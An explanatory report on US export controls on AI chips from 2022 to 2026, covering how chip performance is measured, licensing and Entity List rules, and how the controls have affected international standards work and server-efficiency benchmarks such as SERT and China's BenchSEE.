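# How export controls on AI chips affect security, interoperability and international technical standards

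## What the controls restrict and how technical standards are made

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get government permission before shipping certain processors abroad. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. The United States introduced its main controls on these chips in October 2022, mostly to keep the most powerful ones out of China, and has revised them almost every year since. In May 2019, the US government had already barred American firms from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, without a licence.

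US officials aimed neither measure at technical standards, the written specifications that let products from different makers work together or be measured the same way. But American and Chinese engineers have long written many of these specifications together, tested products against the same benchmarks and used the same software, and the controls disturb all of that. People worry about fragmentation, in which incompatible specifications replace a shared one. How likely that is depends a good deal on what the rules forbid, and they impose less than a complete ban.

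### Licences, the Entity List and foreign-made goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers goods, software and technology, including many ordinary commercial products. Most of them can be exported without a licence. Whether a particular shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

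The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, and entry 3A090 sets performance limits for AI chips. An exporter whose chip exceeds those limits must apply for a licence, and the outcome depends on the review policy for the destination. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that the rule covered. Under an intermediate policy, case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. The "bans" reported in newspapers are usually licence requirements with a presumption of denial. BIS can therefore reopen a trade by changing the review policy while leaving the performance limits in place, as it did in January 2026.

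The Entity List restricts exports according to who receives them. It names organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exports to a company on the list (a listed company) usually require a licence for everything under the regulations, including basic components. The requirement also covers knowledge. Under US law, an engineer who shares unpublished technology with a listed company, in a meeting or by email, has exported it. Published information falls outside the regulations, but this did little to reassure company lawyers in 2019. An exemption now covers certain exchanges in standards work.

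Nearly all leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only shipments from the United States would miss most of them. Two US rules extend the controls to foreign-made products. Under the *de minimis* rule, such a product falls under the regulations if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American content. It covers an item made abroad if the item, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. Since almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools and design software, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can in effect tell a Taiwanese manufacturer which Chinese customers it may serve. BIS used this rule against Huawei in 2020 and for AI chips in 2022, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct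 Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further versions.

Manufacturers now also carry part of the burden of proof. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a chip factory or packaging company to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A statement of the chip's performance from an approved or authorised designer overcomes the presumption, but the customer's word alone does not. In some circumstances, a transistor count below 30 billion also overcomes it. Nvidia's H100, for comparison, has 80 billion transistors.

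### How BIS measures a chip

A control based on performance needs a number that everyone computes in the same way, and BIS did not get there at the first attempt. The 2022 rule multiplied a chip's operations per second by the bit length of its numbers, and companies wrote in to say that there were several ways to count the operations. The 2023 rule settled the counting and gave the result a name, total processing performance (TPP):

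TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), the basic calculation in matrix arithmetic. By convention, the industry counts each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The speed on a chip's data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied.

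The score multiplies operations per second by bit length because chips tend to run about twice as fast on numbers half as long. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits scores 4,800 (300 × 16). A chip that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits gets the same score. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. Makers may leave out the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

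A data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, performs about 148 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 2,400.

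| | H100 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per second at 16 bits | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Area of the processor die | about 814 mm² | about 814 mm² |
| TPP per mm² | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Position under the 2023 limits | more than three times the threshold | below every threshold |

The fourth row matters because buyers could get around a TPP threshold of 4,800 alone by using more, smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A data-centre chip also needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. To avoid this second test, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs a die larger than 270 mm² (1,600 ÷ 5.92), so a buyer who builds a large system from small permitted chips pays for a lot of idle area. A lower tier covered data-centre chips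 with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers of these chips could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection.

The H20's total processing performance is 32 points below the export-control threshold of 2,400, and its performance density is slightly below the threshold of 3.2. This is probably not a coincidence. Nvidia used a full-size die with much of its computing capacity switched off, which lowers both density and speed.

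TPP is a decent proxy for how useful a chip is in training a model, but it leaves out memory. Running a finished model for many users depends heavily on how fast the chip reads its memory, and the H20 was faster at this than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, regardless of its TPP. Later rules also limited memory speed.

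### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. It covered AI chips, the computers that contain them, and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also required American citizens and firms to get a licence to support the production of certain chips in China. The rule restricted AI chips that reached both the 4,800 threshold and a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed of its A100 and H100 but lowered the exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second.

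By October 2023 BIS had concluded that chips of this kind were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had meant to stop. It dropped the data-exchange test and added one based on performance density. It also widened the list of countries, because Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres outside China. From 17 November 2023 the licence requirement applied to exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that advanced AI models could improve weapons design, battlefield decisions and cyber attacks, and that China meant to use them to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

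The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the last week of the Biden administration, would have replaced a policy focused on China with a global one. It sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips everywhere and added a control on the weights (learned parameters) of certain closed models. Industry and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies spent the next year and a half unsure which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to clarify that the requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which predated the abandoned rule, had never lapsed.

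In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for direct exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Nvidia H200 qualifies, so Chinese companies might lawfully buy it, although its TPP, which matches the H100's, is more than three times the level that had triggered a near-certain refusal since 2022. AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, does not.

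The conditions require that the chip already be on sale in the United States, that the exporter show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that total shipments to China and Macau not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. Security conditions include testing the chips in an American laboratory before export. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result, which suggests a modest opening. The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

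A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip can rent one in Malaysia through the cloud. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in a January 2009 advisory opinion that this involved no export, and repeated that view in 2014. BIS sharply narrowed its position in a rule that went on public display on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November. The rule aims to stop anyone circumventing the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

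The control still works through a licence on the chip and does not regulate the rental contract directly. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold equals the combined TPP of about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Morrison Foerster explains that sites sharing their workload over a network count as one data centre, that the control still applies to the chips if their use changes later, and that the *de minimis* allowance does not apply. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

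*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the new restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. Both law firms instead read the rule as depending on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data centre is, and their reading fits the rule's stated purpose.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. The Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" (quoted in Johnson) that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The rule also formally repealed most of the January 2025 framework. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the text. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December by the semiconductor research firm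 SemiAnalysis, treats the rule as settled policy, with further bills on the way in Congress. It cites press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries.

### How technical standards come about

A formal standard comes from a recognised standards body with published procedures. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national bodies, one for each country. An ISO draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association based in the United States. Individuals and companies vote on its drafts, which need 75 per cent approval.

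Standards bodies do much the same work before a vote. Somebody proposes a project, a working group forms, and its members submit technical contributions, argue over them, circulate drafts and answer comments, often for years. One example in AI hardware is IEEE 754, which defines how a processor stores and rounds fractional numbers, so a 16-bit number in the standard format represents the same value on chips from different makers.

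Industry consortia write standards more quickly. A group of companies founds an organisation, and its members pay a fee, sign an agreement about patents and write the specification. One such consortium, the PCI Special Interest Group, produces PCI Express, which most accelerator cards use to connect to the rest of a server. Because the specification is shared, a server maker can include a slot without knowing which company's card will go in it.

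A de facto standard emerges without a formal meeting, when one company's product becomes so common that everyone else has to work with it. The usual example in AI is CUDA, the programming system that Nvidia launched in 2006 for its own chips. Researchers learned CUDA, developers built libraries on it, and rival chipmakers have had to imitate it or offer ways to convert code written for it. Nvidia alone decides what goes into the next version.

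A specification can move from one of these categories to another. Ethernet, which links servers in many AI clusters, began as a specification that Xerox, Intel and Digital Equipment published in 1980, and became an IEEE standard a few years later.

A common specification reduces the number of software adaptations that engineers must write and maintain. For example, if ten AI programs have to run on eight makes of chip, and every program needs its own adaptation for every chip, engineers must maintain 80 adaptations. If all the programs and chips support one interface, they need only 18 (ten plus eight), and a ninth chip adds one more instead of ten. If the same programs and chips are split into two camps, each with five programs, four chips and its own interface, the total is still 18, as long as nobody wants to run one camp's programs on the other's chips. Fragmentation therefore adds work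 mainly for those who have to work across both camps, such as a software project with users in both countries or a third country that buys from both.

Common specifications also make comparison possible, as the export rules show. BIS had to define what counts as an operation before it could say which chips were too powerful, and it took the definition from an industry convention for data sheets. If American and Chinese chipmakers had counted operations differently, a figure of 4,800 would have meant different things for their chips. Buyers also need a common measure to compare prices, and governments need one to judge how far ahead or behind a rival is.

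Standards also bring income and influence. A company whose patented method is included in a specification can collect royalties from everyone who implements it, and the engineers who wrote the draft usually have a head start in building the product. That is why Huawei and its American competitors send people to standards meetings, and why losing a seat matters.

### Three routes from the controls to shared standards

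The most direct effect of the controls is loss of access to the chips. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips buys domestic ones, most often from Huawei's Ascend line. Its CUDA code does not run on them unchanged, so its engineers rewrite it for Huawei's software. After doing that work, they have less reason to return to Nvidia when the rules loosen, and every library they write makes it easier for the next laboratory to switch. Losing access to the chips mainly affects de facto standards, because these are built into the products themselves.

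The pressure on developers to rewrite their software is weaker than the text of the rules implies, since access to Nvidia chips has never been fully cut off. Developers who can still get them, smuggled or rented, can put off the rewriting. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts of capacity. Part of their evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. They acknowledge that much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China logs the country where a machine was made, Taiwan logs the country it ships to, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, since machines that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what AI servers cost. The total comes from a firm that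 sells such estimates and rests partly on private sources, but the error would have to be very large for the true figure to be near zero.

Companies can also end up outside shared standards work. This results far more from the Entity List than from the chip rules, and it can happen even when no AI chip is involved. Once a company is listed, lawyers at American firms and standards bodies ask whether a draft, a test result or a remark in a working group counts as an export of technology. If they are unsure, they tell their engineers to stay silent, or the body restricts the listed company's participation. The company then has a reason to take its proposals to an organisation where the question does not arise. Such caution can easily go further than the law requires. A commenter on the October 2022 rule warned BIS that firms without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" and cut off legitimate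 trade. BIS disputed that only a handful of experts could follow the rules, but it still simplified them.

American officials worry about Huawei equipment in networks, and Chinese officials worry about what an American chip might transmit or disable. A buyer who shares these worries will refuse a product even when it is legal to buy, and will want security specifications that its own side wrote and can inspect. Export rules add to the distrust when they require checks on the chips or the customer. For example, the January 2026 rule gave Chinese companies a lawful way to apply for the H200 and left the Entity List unchanged. But it also required an American laboratory to examine the chips before shipment, which a wary official in Beijing could take as another reason not to buy them.

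## How trade restrictions reach standards meetings

A conversation can count as an export because BIS defines the "release" of technology broadly. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release includes exchanging technology with a foreigner in speech or writing, in the United States or abroad, and letting a foreigner inspect a device closely enough to learn controlled details. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American engineer who explains an unpublished design to a Chinese visitor in California has therefore exported it to China.

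Much commercial technology falls into two low-sensitivity categories that rarely need a licence for China. The first, EAR99, covers items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the control list. The second covers items that are on the list only because of anti-terrorism controls, which mainly affect countries such as Iran and North Korea. But the licence requirement for a company on the Entity List usually covers both categories. An engineer may therefore need a licence to make a remark in front of someone from Huawei that they could make freely to most Chinese companies.

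The exclusion for published information works well for open-source programmers, who post their changes on a public website at once. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains that standards committees publish more slowly. Their members may discuss several approaches in private and publish only the text they agree on, so some of what they share never becomes public.

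### Huawei's listing and the IEEE episode

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Four days later it issued a 90-day *Temporary General License* (2019), which allowed people, among other things, to tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment and to engage with the company "as necessary for the development of 5G standards". The clause's examples of suitable standards bodies, reproduced on the trade-law site International Trade Insights, include IEEE, ISO and 3GPP, the partnership that writes the main mobile-network standards. Anyone using the licence had to prepare a certification statement.

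IEEE is a New York corporation, so US law applies to its activities everywhere, and the new licence mentioned it by name. On 22 May IEEE warned its members that an email or a conversation could count as a transfer, and that violations could bring heavy fines or prison. Employees of listed companies could stay members, speak at open conferences, publish papers and vote on how IEEE was run. They could not join closed technical discussions or see other people's manuscripts before IEEE had accepted them, so they could not serve as ordinary peer reviewers. IEEE dealt with standards development in a separate statement.

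The limit on reviewers caused an uproar. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, said it would suspend all dealings with IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. IEEE asked the US government what the rules required, received an answer on 31 May and lifted the limits on reviewers and editors on 2 June. In *A message from the IEEE President* (2019), José Moura told members that the limits were meant to protect volunteers from legal risk. He later complained in The Institute (2019), IEEE's member magazine, that people had wrongly reported a total ban on Huawei employees, and said standards work had stayed open to them throughout.

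Closed technical discussions were still off limits after the reversal. Under IEEE's revised guidance (2019), a meeting was open only if any fee was reasonably related to the cost, IEEE intended that all interested and technically qualified people could attend, and attendees were free to take notes.

IEEE's limits on reviewers from Huawei lasted 11 days and mostly concerned journals, so they are weak evidence of damage to standards. They are better evidence of over-compliance, because IEEE's lawyers read the rules more strictly than the government later did. A Chinese partner threatened to leave before it was clear what the law meant. Several other US-based standards groups also restricted Huawei's participation around that time.

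The 5G clause had meanwhile raised the question of whether engineers who needed permission to discuss 5G with Huawei also needed it to discuss Wi-Fi or chips. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, thought they did not, and told BIS in June 2019 that the regulations had never covered open standards discussions. BIS dropped the clause in August on the grounds that the existing rules were enough, which ANSI (2019) saw as broadly in line with its own position.

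On the same day, though, BIS published the much less reassuring *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities* (2019), which listed activities that required a licence if they disclosed controlled, unpublished technology to a listed company. They included taking part in a closed working group, emailing documents within a standards body, uploading them to a private repository and giving a presentation behind closed doors. The requirement applied whether the organisation called itself an international standards body or a consortium. Since much committee work takes one of these forms, a cautious lawyer could easily conclude that it was safest to say nothing.

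### Three attempts at an exemption

BIS withdrew the opinion in June 2020, when it issued the first version of the standards exemption. The exemption let people release low-sensitivity technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence if they did so to help develop or revise a standard in a "standards organization". BIS took its definition of that term from a White House budget office circular.

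Industry welcomed the rule but found it too narrow. *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (BIS, 2022) summarises 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations. Eight commenters pointed out that other listed companies also took part in standards work. An American delegate might not know that one was present, because participants in bodies made up of national delegations declare their country but need not name their employer. Eleven commenters wanted the exemption to include software, because committees share sample code to show how a proposal would perform. Applying for licences was hardly practical because dozens of American companies might sit on one committee.

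The September 2022 rule extended the exemption to everyone on the Entity List and added software and some cryptography. BIS also replaced its definition of a standards organisation with a definition of a "standards-related activity". To qualify, participants had to intend to publish the resulting standard.

The new version had a serious gap because it removed only the licence requirement under section 744.11, the general Entity List provision. BIS also restricts recipients under other provisions, such as the one on military end users, and it added more than 400 organisations to the list under those provisions between the 2020 and 2024 rules. A company that wanted to use the exemption had to find out who was attending a meeting and which provision applied to them. One commenter expected its legal department to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed company might appear.

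The 2022 definition also had smaller faults. It left out mandatory standards, although governments often write voluntary standards into law. It also did not make clear whether it covered work done after a standard was published, when most testing of finished products takes place.

In July 2024, BIS dealt with these problems by changing how the exemption works (BIS, 2024). Earlier versions waived a licence requirement for certain recipients. The new version puts qualifying exchanges outside the regulations, so the reason BIS restricted a recipient no longer matters. BIS also removed the reference to mandatory standards and clarified that the exemption covers work on already published standards.

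The table shows how the rules would have treated an unpublished, low-sensitivity proposal for exchanging data between AI chips. It assumes that the American presents the proposal in a recognised standards body that intends to publish the result.

| Rule in force | Showing it to Huawei | Showing it to another company listed under section 744.11 | Showing it to a company listed as a military end user |
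| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary licence, May 2019 | Licence needed, since the clause covered only 5G | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| June 2020 | Allowed, but not with software | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| September 2022 | Allowed | Allowed | Licence needed |
| July 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### How BIS described the damage

In the 2024 rule, BIS acknowledged that, as a result of its controls, American companies had "stopped sharing information and data" in international standards bodies, partly because listed companies other than Huawei were taking part. It said standards bodies had also come to see the United States as "a less than ideal place" to meet because the controls made their proceedings less open. (The foundation behind RISC-V, an open chip instruction set, had already decided in 2019 to move its legal home to Switzerland.) BIS concluded that losing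 American influence over standards was a far greater threat to national security than letting listed companies hear low-level technical information.

BIS's admission that its own rules backfired is somewhat credible, but the agency did not count the companies that stopped contributing, the meetings that moved or the proposals that were never submitted. Much of its evidence came from companies and industry groups that wanted looser rules, and it received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 version. One of the nine commenters said the 2022 rule had already reduced its compliance burden.

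Difficulty entering the United States, as well as export controls, gave standards bodies a reason to meet elsewhere. A commenter on the 2020 rule mentioned that some members already had trouble entering the country for meetings. The controls probably discouraged American participation, but the public record does not show by how much.

### What the exemption covers now

An exchange qualifies only if it is for standards work. BIS defined this broadly to include developing, adopting, interpreting, applying and revising a standard, and checking that products conform to it. The Linux Foundation concludes from BIS's replies to commenters that the definition also covers disclosing security flaws related to a standard, and technical exchanges at a "plugfest", where competitors connect their products to find out why they do not work together. People taking part in an exchange need not belong to the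 organisation that wrote the standard.

The technology or software must also be of a permitted kind. EAR99 items and items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons qualify. Specified technology and software for cryptographic functions also qualify, despite tighter controls, because it is hard to write a modern communications standard without discussing encryption. The Linux Foundation's summary also lists certain technology for commercial satellites and spacecraft, which was not in the July 2024 text.

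Finally, the standard must already be public, or the participants must intend to publish it. Many standards bodies charge for their documents or give them only to members, and several asked whether this disqualified them. BIS replied that it did not, as long as any interested member of the public could join by paying dues. The Linux Foundation suggests keeping clear evidence of the intention to publish, such as meeting minutes.

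The exemption covers technology and software but not hardware, so a company still needs a licence to send a listed company a test board. It also does not cover specifications that a few invited companies intend to keep private. Some commenters asked BIS to include general discussion of industry trends and emerging issues, which makes up a large part of these meetings, but BIS did not add it to the text. US Treasury sanctions apply separately. The exemption also does not cover the most sensitive technology, including the design of advanced AI chips.

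The 2024 rule is formally an interim rule, although it took effect the day BIS published it. The exemption was still in the regulations in April 2026.

### A committee on links between AI chips

Suppose an American chip designer and a Chinese one on the US Entity List each send an engineer to a committee that is writing a specification for links between AI chips. Any company can join by paying dues, and the committee plans to publish the specification.

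The American engineer proposes a format for the data packets that the chips will exchange. Her draft specifies how many bits carry the address, how the receiver detects an error and how it requests the packet again. The exemption probably covers all of this, because BIS places high-speed interconnect devices under entry 4A994.j of the control list, and entries numbered this way usually carry only anti-terrorism controls. Her company would still have to check the classification of the particular technology before she spoke. If the technology carries no stricter controls, she can present the draft, answer questions about it and hand out a small program that simulates the link. She can probably also explain how the link would encrypt its traffic.

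The Chinese engineer then asks the American how her company's chip achieves so few errors at such a high speed. A full answer would describe the transmitter circuit and its layout. If the chip exceeds the limits in entry 3A090, that information is technology for developing a controlled AI chip, and the exemption does not apply. BIS treats the knowledge as sensitive, as well as the product. For example, its November 2026 rule on data centres covers such chips and their associated software and technology, as Morrison Foerster explains. The American can safely state the error rate that the specification should require and propose a way to measure it. She needs a licence to explain how her company meets that requirement.

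US export law leaves the Chinese engineer much freer to talk than the American. It restricts what his company may receive, but generally doesn't cover what the company developed without American technology. He can describe his own chip in as much detail as his employer and Chinese law allow, argue against her format and propose another. This gives him a small advantage in debate, since she may be unable to present the best evidence for her own design. However, if controlled American technology reached him by some other route, passing it to another company could be a violation too.

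The exemption for standards work depends on the purpose of a conversation, so an American participant and engineers from a Chinese company can keep discussing the packet format privately during a coffee break. It does not cover a discussion of next year's products. At a later plugfest, where companies test whether their products work together, it would not cover the American lending the Chinese company a prototype or letting its engineers examine one closely enough to learn how the chip worked. They could still discuss why the two products failed to connect, as long as the information was of a permitted kind.

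### Affiliates of listed companies

A wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically on the Entity List. BIS set out to change this on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule applies the restrictions to any organisation in which one or more listed companies hold at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. Their stakes are added together, so a chip designer owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another falls under the rule.

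The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. The rule was still suspended in early December 2026 and will return in January unless BIS acts again.

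The rule's return would change little for conversations that qualify for the standards exemption, because the exemption applies regardless of who owns the listener's employer. It would affect other exchanges at or around a meeting, such as sharing sample hardware or more sensitive technology, or discussing other business. For these, a company would have to find out who owns each participant's employer, whereas today it can search for a name on a list. BIS estimated that suspending the rule would save 245 licence applications in a year. That number is small, but it doesn't include meetings that companies might skip to avoid checking ownership.

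IEEE faced a version of this problem in 2019. Some IEEE committees have individual members and others have corporate members. An employee of an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company could take part as an individual without restriction. If the same employee represented the subsidiary on a corporate committee, IEEE applied the parent's restrictions, because under its rules the parent could take over the subsidiary's membership and decide its vote.

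### Whether listed companies should be in the room

One argument for keeping listed companies out of standards meetings is that know-how could leak to them. Engineers who want a committee to adopt their proposal have to explain why it works, and a good explanation may contain know-how that never appears in the standard. Over several years, a listed company could learn a lot just by asking sensible questions. BIS recognized this risk in 2019, when its examples of restricted disclosures included schematics, flowcharts and prototypes.

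Chinese state influence is the other worry. BIS says that adversarial countries coordinate and subsidise work in international standards bodies to benefit their own companies. A company with such support can afford to send more delegates and submit more proposals, so it has a better chance of getting its patents into a standard.

Supporters of the exemption reply that published standards reveal little sensitive design knowledge. A specification for a chip link defines how two products must behave where they connect, and two companies can meet it with circuits of very different quality. One commenter quoted in BIS's 2022 rule said that the unpublished technology people need to share in standards work is generally EAR99 or subject only to anti-terrorism controls, and BIS largely accepted this.

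BIS also made a stronger claim, that the publication requirement "undermines any risk of unwanted transfer of proprietary technology", as the trade-control journal WorldECR (2022) reported. That goes too far, because the requirement applies to the finished standard. If a company presents a detailed proposal and the committee rejects it, the proposal may never be published, but the exemption still covers the presentation. The limit on the kind of technology gives better protection, because it keeps advanced chip designs out of the exemption whatever the committee publishes. However, it depends on engineers knowing where the limit lies and remembering it during a debate.

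Keeping American engineers from speaking does not reduce state influence in a standards body that Chinese companies can still attend. Excluding the Chinese companies also carries risks. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that large companies shut out of a standard might write a competing one and not disclose the security flaws they find.

Another commenter on the 2020 rule raised patents. Standards bodies often ask participants to promise to license any patent that a standard requires on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. A company outside the body has made no such promise, so if it owns a patent that every compliant chip must use, it can demand a much higher price or sue the manufacturers.

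## Shared benchmarks and what happened when companies were excluded

Some excluded companies had already written a competing standard by the time a commenter warned BIS that this might happen. American rules had cut Huawei off from the test that the United States, the European Union and Japan use to measure servers' energy efficiency, and China was building its own test.

A benchmark is a test that gives every machine the same tasks and measures how well each one does them. Many benchmarks are programs, so a company needs the software itself as well as a description of the method. That makes them more exposed to export controls than a written specification. Chinese companies have also largely disappeared from the published results of MLPerf, the main speed test for AI chips, but the reasons there are much less clear.

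### SERT and the first exemption

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is an American non-profit consortium of computer companies and universities. Its Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT) runs small programs on a server at several load levels while a meter records the power used. A test takes about two and a half hours and produces a single score for performance per watt, according to DatacenterDynamics' *SPEC forms international group to set data center performance standards*. SERT was designed for ordinary servers. According to SPEC's *SERT® 3 Suite*, a new version that also covers AI workloads is still in development.

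SERT is the primary test method for the international standard ISO/IEC 21836, and the US Energy Star programme, the EU's server rules and Japan's Top Runner programme all use it, according to SPEC's *U.S. BIS Regulation and the International Standards Group (ISG)*. The standard sets no pass mark, so each government chooses its own.

After BIS listed Huawei and the supercomputer maker Sugon in 2019, SPEC ended the membership of Huawei and other listed Chinese companies for fear of breaking the law. SPEC had 12 Chinese member companies by its own count, though not all of them were listed. ITIF, a Washington think tank that supported the sanctions on Huawei but opposed their effect on standards, gives the fullest account in *The U.S.-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards*.

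The June 2020 exemption did not help, because it left out software and defined a standard too narrowly to include a measuring program. This was a problem for SERT, the program that the method in ISO/IEC 21836 requires in practice. Lange's *SPEC Advocacy to Clarify U.S. Position on Inclusive Approach to Global Technology* recounts how SPEC asked the Commerce Secretary to count a "standardized benchmark" as a standard. SPEC hired a former assistant secretary of commerce to help its lawyers, and lobbied alongside the European Commission and 17 other organisations. It also set up a separate International Standards Group so that listed companies could one day work on SERT without being involved in SPEC's other projects.

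Huawei had not sat on the committee that maintains SERT, according to ITIF, so it lost little direct influence over the tool. Losing the right to license and update the software was more serious. If Beijing had made SERT compulsory, Huawei would have needed a program it could not lawfully obtain in order to sell servers in its own country, which a Chinese regulator seems unlikely to have accepted.

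### How China built BenchSEE

China was interested in having its own test before the listings. In April 2018 the China National Institute of Standardization (CNIS), a government institute, published a draft server rule with its own efficiency metric. *Response to CNIS Server Efficiency Standard August 2018* (2018), by the Green Grid, an industry group that works on data-centre efficiency, criticised the draft for combining several test methods. ITIF reports that CNIS then worked with the Green Grid to adopt SERT instead, and that a later draft made SERT the only permitted test.

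After the listings, CNIS and the excluded companies developed the Benchmark of Server Energy Efficiency (BenchSEE). The timing suggests that the American restrictions were decisive, but CNIS had designed its own metric a year before the restrictions and might have returned to it anyway. The account of the SERT-only draft also comes mainly from ITIF, which was arguing for a change in American policy.

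BenchSEE is similar to SERT in design. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Minimum allowable values of energy efficiency and energy efficiency grades for servers* (2023), a draft that China notified to the World Trade Organization, gives the formula:

server score = processor score^0.65 × memory score^0.30 × storage score^0.05

Doubling the processor score raises the total by about 57 per cent (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57), while doubling the storage score raises it by less than 4 per cent. SERT uses the same weights for the three parts, but its underlying programs differ, so a score on one tool can't replace a score on the other.

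Foreign companies had some say in the early versions of BenchSEE. SPEC volunteers worked over weekends to test one version on eight systems with three processor architectures before a tight deadline. CNIS rewrote the test programs in Java after industry comments, but The Green Grid's *BenchSEE v2.0.1 Feedback and Comments* (2021) still found "serious foundational issues". ITIF complains that CNIS stopped responding to comments on later versions, that outsiders cannot see who makes the decisions, and that the government could alter the test to favour Chinese products.

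BenchSEE seems to work well enough as software. In *A User Evaluation Report of Energy Efficiency Benchmark*, Tabaro, Sayed and Jaber ran it ten times at Queen Mary University of London without a crash. The results varied by 3 per cent or less for 33 of the 40 combinations of task and load. They didn't test whether BenchSEE treats different makers fairly, which is ITIF's main worry.

### China's server rule and the cost of two tests

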